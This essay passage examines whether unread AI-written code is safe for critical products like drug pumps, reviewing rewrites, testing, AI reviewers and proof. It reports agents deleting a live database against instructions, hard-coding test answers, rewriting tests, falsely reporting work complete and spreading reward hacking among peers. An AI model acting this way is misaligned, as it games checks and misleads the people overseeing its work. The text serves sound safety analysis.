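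GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote its Copilot runtime in Rust. The runtime is the software that manages the Copilot agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models. Toub (2026), who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in model use to produce more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team moved the program piece by piece in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

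The human reviewers can't have read everything closely. Jovanović notes that no human read all of the Rust, and the average pull request would have held over 6,000 lines. Still, replacing the software in pieces has a safety advantage over Bun's single merge, because when something breaks, the team can look first at the piece it has just replaced. GitHub also left the fastest way of running the new software off by default. Sumner's account is more useful for judging reliability because it counts the faults and explains how they arose.

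### Changing the code later

A device maker may have to maintain a pump's software for many years, so people need to be able to change the code without breaking it. The evidence is weakest on this point, because agents have only recently begun writing whole programs and nobody has yet maintained one for long.

Sumner planned for this by asking for a literal translation instead of well-styled Rust, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new. That helps as long as those people stay. Because the translation was literal, Bun still has about 27,000 lines in blocks marked "unsafe", where the Rust compiler relaxes some of its memory checks. Sumner expects that number to fall.

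Piirainen, a developer who had moved all of their work to Bun, is more pessimistic in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. They point to more than 5,000 open pull requests and a delayed release that Sumner had first promised for 7 July. In one month a bot account made 15,800 commits, or recorded changes, while Sumner made 790. The delays and the long queue suggest that the people in charge of Bun can no longer follow most of what happens to it, which makes future changes depend on the agents too, although they do not prove that the code is bad.

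At Microsoft, the agent's weakness was design. When asked to make the .NET runtime use a Windows encryption library for a particular calculation, it first mixed together the code for different operating systems, and Microsoft abandoned the change after more than 20 commits. The engineer concluded that the agent was excellent at carrying out well-specified changes and relatively poor at working out a design. Poor design is among the problems that human code review catches best, and tests rarely detect it.

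### Failures in production

Stories about AI causing outages often mix up faulty code that an AI wrote with harmful actions that an agent took. Reviewing the code before release can prevent only the first.

In the best-known case, the harm came from an action the AI agent took, not from the program it had written. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

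A similar incident occurred at Amazon, though the company disputes how much AI had to do with it. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December, after the company's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically wrongly set access permissions, and said the interruption affected a single service in one region. Under either explanation, the remedy is to limit what an agent can access.

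Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, is a clearer case of bad code. In February 2026 an update to its software valued a token worth over $2,000 at about $1.12, leaving the service with about $1.8 million in bad debt. The code omitted a multiplication, so it treated the token's price in another cryptocurrency as a price in dollars. Moonwell described the problem as a misconfigured price source. Outsiders then noticed that the project's records credited Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the change. A reviewer who checked the price's currency would have found the fault, and so would a test that compared the price with the market. People make this mistake too, so one case doesn't show that AI makes it more often.

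Fairly few failures of AI-written code in production have been documented, but that is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Dramatic incidents, such as a deleted database, tend to attract press coverage, but companies seldom publish which code caused an ordinary outage, let alone whether AI wrote it.

### What agents leave out of their reports

A team that doesn't read the code learns about it partly from what the agent reports, and those reports can be wrong. Replit's agent wrongly reported that Lemkin's database could not be restored. During the Bun rewrite, when the task was to get the program to compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that would not compile. Sumner caught this by watching the output and changed the instructions. Before merging the code, Sumner also checked by hand that the tests were really running.

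Newer models have not solved this problem. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

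An omission of this kind may be more dangerous than an ordinary coding error. Suppose the pump's agent can't find the file of maximum doses for infants, uses the adult figures to finish, and reports that the dose limiter is complete. The code will run and pass any test built on the same adult figures, so the only useful warning would have been a sentence in the agent's report saying that it had used them.

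### Why averages miss the worst faults

Even if AI-written code had fewer faults on average than human code, it could still be more dangerous, because an average fault rate doesn't reflect how serious each fault is. Suppose human programmers leave 100 faults in a pump's software, one of which could kill a patient, and an agent leaves 50, two of which could. None of the figures above would show this difference, because Microsoft's reverts and Bun's regressions include everything from crashes to a stray letter on the screen.

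Samples of this size can also easily miss rare faults. If one in every thousand accepted changes contained a catastrophic fault, there would still be a 59% chance of finding none in 535 changes. That rate would be intolerable for a product that goes through thousands of changes, yet Microsoft's data could not rule it out. Its data on human changes also could not rule out rates much below one in a few thousand, which is why safety engineers don't rely on averages for human programmers either.

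The total number of faults also depends on the amount of code. If agents halved the number of faults per line, a company whose output had grown eightfold, as Anthropic's has, would still have four times as many faults. A pump maker can avoid this by writing no more code than the pump needs.

Finally, an average fault rate doesn't measure how likely different products are to share the same fault. Different programmers tend to make somewhat different mistakes, so a misunderstanding at one pump maker may not occur at its competitors. If they all use the same model, an ambiguous requirement may lead to the same mistake in all their pumps. Even if the fault rate per pump fell, a single fault could appear in every hospital at once, including in the spare pumps that nurses would switch to.

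## What testing can establish

A team that releases code without reading it can still learn about it by testing it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Testers call the source of the right answer the oracle, which may be a pharmacist's calculation, a general rule or another program. The third premise relies heavily on tests, so it matters what each kind of test could reveal about unread code.

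### Test methods for unread code

The basic method is to derive tests from the requirements. If the pump must never exceed the pharmacist's maximum, a tester can set a maximum of 5 millilitres an hour, request 4, 5 and 6, and check that the pump rejects only the 6. Such tests can reveal that the code fails to do something it should, but they reveal little about what else it does. GPT-5.2 added an unrequested decoder to one of Öztop's routines, and a tester working from the requirements would have had no reason to test it.

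Structural coverage fills some of that gap by measuring how much of the code the tests ran. If tests derived from the requirements never reach some lines, a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. This is very useful for unread code because it shows a person which lines nobody has accounted for.

The simplest measure counts lines. A much stricter one, which aviation requires for its most critical software, is modified condition/decision coverage. To achieve it, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the pump should sound an alarm when it is running and there is either air in the line or a blockage. The decision has the form "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

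| Test | A: pump running | B: air in line | C: line blocked | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the alarm changes, so A can change the alarm by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A team that ran only tests 1 and 2 would see the alarm both on and off, but both tests would pass even if the agent had left blockages out of the code.

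Test coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests run, so it can be complete even if the agent never wrote a check for a dying battery. An agent can also reach full coverage with tests that run every line without checking any results.

Mutation testing, one of Martin's constraints, exposes such empty tests. If the tests still pass after a tool changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in the code, they would probably have missed a real fault of that kind. This makes mutation testing especially valuable when an agent wrote the tests. But it can't help with the battery either, since the tool can only alter existing code.

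Property-based testing checks a rule that must hold for every input, instead of comparing each output with a known right answer. A tool generates thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the pump, the rule might be that the rate never exceeds the maximum, whatever buttons the nurse presses and in whatever order. The tool will try sequences that no tester would think of, but a person still has to supply the rule. In Öztop's study, Claude made three attempts at an encoding meant to remove zeros, and two of them added extra zeros. Testing the rule that the encoded message contains no zeros should have exposed both errors.

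Fuzzing requires the least knowledge of the program. A fuzzer sends it huge amounts of random or malformed input and watches for crashes, freezes and illegal uses of memory. A fuzzer that detects out-of-bounds memory reads could have found the Heartbleed bug. However, it would miss an error that makes a pump deliver ten times the right dose without triggering any of these faults.

### Writing code to pass the tests

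These methods work best when the programmer wants a working pump and uses the tests to check whether it works. A coding agent may aim only to pass the tests, as StrongDM's agents did when they wrote "return true". McCarthy points out that an agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is stored alongside the code.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes other versions of this behaviour. Agents changed the expected outputs, or wrote code that recognised the file names and sample values in the tests they could see. One agent working on a date library wrote its logic to fit the settings in a visible test, so the code might not work with other settings.

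*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a good test result can be. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. A hidden set of tests combined the same features without adding any requirements, so a program that met the specification should have passed both sets. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

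The most blatant case was a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a long-established compiler, and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The agent's "compiler" looked up each program in this table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Anyone who had opened the file would have noticed within minutes that it wasn't a compiler.

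Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that each worked alone but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns from joined tables. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rightly warns that failing hidden tests doesn't prove cheating. But the distinction hardly matters to the pump maker, because a bug can cause the same overdose as a deliberate exploit.

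When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the set the agents could see, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none closed the gap completely. Today's models would therefore probably do better than the ones in this study, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

A compiler built at Anthropic is harder to judge. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote it in 100,000 lines of Rust for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and, according to InfoQ (2026), passed 99% of a demanding set of tests made for GCC. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by a developer of the proof language Lean, objects that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its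 tests and will not generalise. The essay suggests that property-based testing would probably have caught this, but that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy.

Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler Clang, is more favourable in *The Claude C Compiler*. He calls Anthropic's compiler a milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he also thinks that several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and that the list of reported bugs appears to confirm that the compiler works less well on other programs. The compiler can build Linux, so it clearly does more than return stored answers. Still, a 99% pass rate on tests that guided the work is weaker evidence than the same rate on tests the agents had never encountered.

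### StrongDM's scenarios and simulated services

StrongDM responded to the gaming with scenarios, which it often hides from the coding agents. Each covers a complete task, such as giving a new employee access to the right systems. Willison compares them to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

The scenarios depend on other companies' services, so StrongDM had agents build working imitations of six of them, including Slack and the login service Okta. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that behaved the same way. The team also aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that customers use to connect to the real service. The imitations let StrongDM run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

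Finally, StrongDM replaced pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction. A language model evaluates each run of each scenario, and the score is the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team wanted a fraction because much of its software contains an AI agent and doesn't behave identically every time.

The results from Zhao and colleagues show why hiding the scenarios is a good idea. But the benefit fades if the agents keep revising the code in response to the scores, because they can gradually fit it to scenarios they have never seen. A team building a pump would need to reserve some scenarios for a final check, then write new ones if the pump failed that check.

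The imitations are only as accurate as the documentation. Suppose the pump gets patients' weights from a hospital's records system, which sends kilograms according to its documentation. If one hospital has set up its system to send pounds, the pump will pass every scenario and then give that hospital's patients more than twice the right dose.

The satisfaction score is the weakest part for safety purposes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* notes that no industry standard sets a sufficient score, and that an AI judge may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. The score also treats all failures alike. If 99.9% of runs satisfy the nurse, the remaining 0.1% could be slow screens or overdoses. A pump maker would have to count dangerous failures separately and aim for none.

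### How many tests are enough

Even if agents never gamed a test, there would be a limit to what passing tests could show. Suppose a program fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To show with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, testers have to run the program without a failure for so long that a program with rate r would have only a 1% chance of lasting that long. Solving e^(−rt) = 0.01 gives a t of about 4.6/r hours.

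For the most dangerous failures in airliners, the usual target is no more than one in a billion hours. Showing this would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years for one copy of the program. A pump maker with a target of one overdose in ten million hours would need 46 million hours, or more than five years of continuous running for a thousand pumps.

Some systems, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, act only when needed. For these, testers count demands, the occasions when the system has to act, instead of hours. Supporting a target of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, according to the tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). If each simulated emergency took a minute, one computer could finish in about a month. Testing can therefore provide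 strong evidence that a system meets a modest target, but almost none that it meets an extreme one.

Having agents test and fix code until nothing fails wouldn't be enough to justify leaving it unread, even though agents never get tired. Butler and Finelli show why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. In one experiment they analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to less than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the standard for flight controls after 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug appears more rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

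Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions and combining their outputs by vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but proving that they do takes as much testing as before. They allow an exception for a program that receives an input only once a month and whose response to each input testers can check in a tenth of a second. Such a program could in theory meet the flight-control standard after 16 days of testing, but flight controls take ten or more inputs every second, so the exception doesn't cover them. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they find neither option "very appealing."

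Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers have made far more simulated testing possible, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle (the means of judging each test's result) are right. This is a serious problem for a team that doesn't read the code, because if an agent also wrote the pump's simulator, a billion passed tests may show only that the pump's software matches the simulator.

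The 4.6/r formula also has strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that testers detect every failure, which an AI judge estimating probable satisfaction doesn't guarantee. The tests must also present inputs in exactly the same proportions as future use will. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

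### The dispute over failure statistics

Some engineers reject these statistics. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software doesn't have a constant chance of failing. They describe a program that would pass 65,535 tests in a row and fail the next, because its counter returns to zero and makes it give a wrong answer. A program that mishandles leap days could run correctly for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the following day. They also point out that any change to the software normally means starting the count of tests or hours again.

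Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples can't show that the statistical model is wrong, because they break its conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, likewise call it a textbook mistake to test date-dependent software without a proper sample of dates. They say the statistics worked for the main software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and engineers eventually demonstrated this by testing. The target could be so modest because the reactor also had a hard-wired backup.

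The defenders are right about the mathematics, but their reply doesn't much help a team whose code no one has read. To sample dates properly, a tester has to know that the program depends on the date. Someone reading the code would see that, and would probably notice the counter too. Without a reader, the team has to guess what the program depends on or trust what the agent says about it.

Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on good development practice and formal proof. They note that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini are also impressed by this record, but observe that citing it is itself a statistical argument, and that the record came from long service, so it couldn't have justified the first flight.

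*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) combines the two approaches. If good development practice justifies 99% confidence that a program has no dangerous faults, then the chance that it never fails dangerously is at least 99%, however many flights it makes. Test flights provide some protection in case the program does have a fault. Regulators can approve a small fleet for a few months at first, then use that experience to justify a larger fleet for longer. Any failure would undermine the argument, because a program that has failed is not free of faults.

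This is probably the best available account of how testing could support a very demanding target, but it requires a believable starting figure. To get one, Rushby and his co-authors suggest asking regulators how many out of 100 programs developed to the standard would ever fail. Nobody could give a well-founded answer for 100 programs written by agents and read by no one, because there is no record of such programs in safety-critical service. If an agent also rewrites the pump's software every month, experience with last month's version may no longer apply.

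### Comparing a rewrite with the old program

The case for testing is strongest when an agent rewrites a program that already works, because testers can give both versions the same input and investigate every difference in the results. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, so only computer time limits the number of tests. A bank could replay a year of real payments through the old and new versions of its software, and a pump maker could replay recorded treatments. Using real records also helps meet the requirement that test inputs resemble future use.

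The Bun rewrite had a version of this advantage, since its test suite ran unchanged on the old and new programs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes an experiment in which an AI agent translated the compression library zlib into Lean and checked the translation with the library's existing tests. Carlini's agents used GCC in a similar way. When Linux failed to build properly, they could not easily tell which of thousands of files their compiler had got wrong. They had GCC compile a random selection of the files and their own compiler do the rest, which narrowed down where the fault could be.

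An agent can also use an old program to cheat, as the lookup table made from GCC's output shows. The comparison should therefore use inputs the agent hasn't seen, and the new program should run without access to the old one or its saved answers.

Even a perfect match has limits as evidence. Testers have to compare the version that customers will receive. In Bun's case, a missing update step went unnoticed in the developers' test builds. Testers also need to compare timing and memory use, since a pump that calculates the right rate two seconds late may still do harm. If the old program has a fault, a faithful copy will have it too.

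The old program also can't be used to check anything the new one is supposed to do differently. If the pump maker adds a dose limit for infants during the rewrite, the two programs will give different results where the limit applies, and somebody has to determine the correct results separately. The same problem arises when software is moved to a new setting. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight in 1996 after reusing software from Ariane 4. The software had worked on Ariane 4, and a comparison based on that rocket's flights would have found nothing wrong. But Ariane 5 accelerated differently, which produced a value too large for the old code to handle.

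## Whether a second AI can replace an independent reviewer

A second AI could read code that people have no time to read, as copies of Claude did during the Bun rewrite. Whether it can replace a human reviewer depends on how many faults it catches and whether it tends to miss the same ones as the agent that wrote the code.

### Why independence matters

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other. An independent reviewer is therefore no more likely to miss a fault because the author missed it.

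Safety engineers want independence because it lets them multiply the small probabilities of each safeguard failing. Suppose a drug pump's dose limiter fails in one treatment in 1,000, and so does its overdose alarm. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one treatment in a million. But if half of each device's failures come from a battery they share, both fail about once in 2,000 treatments, so adding the alarm only halves the risk.

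The same arithmetic applies to checking code. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is c. A correlation of 0 means that their misses are unrelated, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

p² + c·p(1−p)

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap.

| Correlation c | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
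|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If each checker misses 10% of faults (p) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (c), the second checker misses 55% of the faults that got past the first. Between five and six times as many faults then get past both checkers as would if their misses were independent. Correlation matters more as checkers improve. If each misses only 1% of faults, the same correlation lets about 50 times as many get past both.

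### Programs written separately

Butler and Finelli considered using separately written versions of a program that vote on the output. Engineers once hoped that such versions would fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests,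 including two tests on which eight versions failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the rest.

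In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those programs also passed all of the million further tests. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 tests, nearly four times the 115 predicted. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

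Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But voting removes only mistakes that just one of the three versions makes, and the worst trios still failed on 419 tests. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and studied code authors rather than reviewers, but a reviewer that makes the same mistake about the circle would probably approve the code.

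### Shared mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have given 33%. That baseline is a little unfair, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would presumably exceed 33% too. The more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, which should worry a pump maker more than the 60% figure.

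There are limits to what a panel of AI reviewers can add. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closest to measuring c. It found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If those figures carried over to reviewers that each miss 10% of faults, two AI reviewers would both miss 7.9% of faults, while two human reviewers would both miss between 1.9% and 3.7%. The figures may well not carry over, because forecasting is a different task from reading code, where a reviewer can follow the logic or run the program.

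An AI reviewer can also be too lenient with models from the same company. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This can happen without deliberate favouritism, because a model will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer, and models from one company are somewhat more likely to share wrong answers. If the pump's agent applies a dose limit per hour when the pharmacist meant per day, a reviewer from the same company may misread the limit the same way and miss the error.

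### How many faults AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers could explore the whole project but were not told that there was a bug. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments for 71.9% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier, did so for 47.7%.

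Detection fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where the reviewers more often needed information about the project that was not in the changed lines. They also struggled with large changes and with bugs that depend on distant parts of a program. Some trusted misleading code comments or descriptions of the change, and they seldom ran the code to check. Device software is usually private too, so the lower figures are the better guide for the pump.

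Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report far lower rates. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known defects in 174 changes to Python projects. The older models and simpler reviewing set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of the defects, though judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that assessed it by its comments would therefore badly overrate it. Pereira and colleagues advise using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide which changes are accepted.

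Neither study shows that people would have done better on the same changes. The results from Yang and colleagues are good evidence for using AI alongside human reviewers. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the changes entered the shared code, and 64.2% of those that got past the original review and that people found only later. The lower second figure suggests that people and AI find some of the same bugs hard to catch, but they clearly miss different ones too.

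Replacing the person with a second AI is less promising. Two AI reviewers that each miss 28% of bugs would both miss about 8% if their misses were independent, and about 18% if the correlation between their misses (c) were 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Prompting one agent to explore the project further improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more.

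Repeated review has its own problems. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on 2,269 real back-and-forth reviews between authors and reviewers, and the models did worse as the number of rounds increased. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models judging code against its requirements systematically overcorrect. A false alarm is safer than a missed overdose, but an agent that acts on every objection may break correct code.

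### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reviewers with different blind spots can still lose their independence if they see each other's work, and so can the agents writing the code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

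Agents from one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but it did not stop cheating from spreading among the coding agents. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat themselves. They could still see a way to pass the test in the rejected code. A team that relies on an AI reviewer should therefore keep rejected work where the coding agents can't read it.

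Honest warnings worked better. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Agents who had seen the system accept a cheat were much more likely to cheat on their next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

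These experiments were artificial, since every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the problem has also appeared without a planted cheat. *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (The Next Web) reports that invalid work spread among mathematical agents because the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library.

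Reviewers also have to consider that a model may cause harm deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test.

### AI review of safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The pump's safety case might include the claim that the pump cannot deliver an overdose, supported by narrower claims about the dose limiter and the alarm, with test results for each. If nobody has read the code, people's judgement of the pump rests largely on this document. Like the code, it may be too long to read carefully. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

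Researchers had four AI models review safety cases and similar arguments from medicine, cars and computing. The reviews were fairly good, but some contained invented problems or advice too general to use, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), is more sceptical. It found 14 works that proposed using language models to write such arguments or look for flaws in them, but only eight described a study of how well this worked. Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce arguments or objections that people had already written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.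 But the examples in these studies were small and came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy" and that the tools remain experimental. The models they discuss are now old, and today's would surely find more flaws, but that doesn't fix the studies' weaknesses. A better score on small published examples would still be little evidence of how well a model can review a 500-page safety case. Graydon and Lehman also worry that people supervising the tool may accept a fluent draft without thinking through the argument, which is the hard part of the work. They suggest comparing the AI with a cheaper alternative, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common objections.

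Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, says models can usefully draft safety documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. That restriction would keep a model from inventing a test result, but it would not reveal that the pump's tests all used the adult dose limit.

### Getting closer to independence

Human reviewers also share blind spots. Knight and Leveson found overlapping failures in programs written separately by 27 people, and colleagues at one pump maker have often had the same training and read the same documents. An AI reviewer should therefore be held to the level of overlap between two human engineers, not to zero overlap. The published evidence doesn't show how AI review compares with that standard in safety-critical code.

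Using a reviewer from a different maker is easy but helps only modestly. Kim and colleagues analysed two sets of questions and found that, after allowing for other differences, sharing a maker raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by only about two percentage points on one set and seven on the other. Most shared errors would therefore remain after a change of maker. The team can also give the reviewer only the specification and the code, without the agent's comments or its account of what it did, so that the reviewer has to work out for itself what the code does.

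Combining AI with a conventional tool offers a larger gain, because the two fail for different reasons. *Following Dragons* (2026) describes a system that turns concerns from code reviews into annotations that direct a fuzzer to suspicious parts of a program. With annotations written by a language model, the fuzzer found 24 bugs, including nine it had missed with human-written annotations. The model only has to suggest where to look, and the fuzzer confirms a bug by making the program visibly fail, so a wrong suggestion just wastes some time. A proof checker is similarly unlikely to share a language model's misunderstanding of the code.

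A pump maker could also measure how often the coding agent and the reviewer miss the same faults. It could take 200 known faults from its earlier products, put each back into the code, and record which ones each checker misses. If each misses 20, they would have about two misses in common if their misses were independent, and 11 if the correlation were 0.5. The test would be least informative about faults unlike any the company has found before.

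## Proving code correct instead of reading it

Tests cover only the inputs that a person or tool tries, and a second AI can miss the same errors as the first. A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, and a program checks the proof. If proofs were cheap enough, people could read a short specification instead of the code. For decades, proofs cost far too much for almost any product, but AI has quickly reduced the cost.

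### One short function, step by step

Formal verification needs a specification, some code, a proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a checker that accepts or rejects the proof.

Suppose a patient can press a button to request extra doses from the drug pump, and the pump has to keep the day's total within a maximum. The code could work like this:

1. Start the day with a total of zero.
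2. For each request, add the requested dose to the total.
3. If the sum is no higher than the maximum, give the dose and keep the sum as the new total. Otherwise, refuse the dose and leave the total as it was.

The specification is that the total dose given in a day never exceeds the maximum, however many requests there are and whatever their size. It assumes that neither the doses nor the maximum can be negative.

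No tester could try every possible series of requests. A proof covers them all by using an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the code repeats. Here the invariant is that the total equals the amount given so far and is no higher than the maximum.

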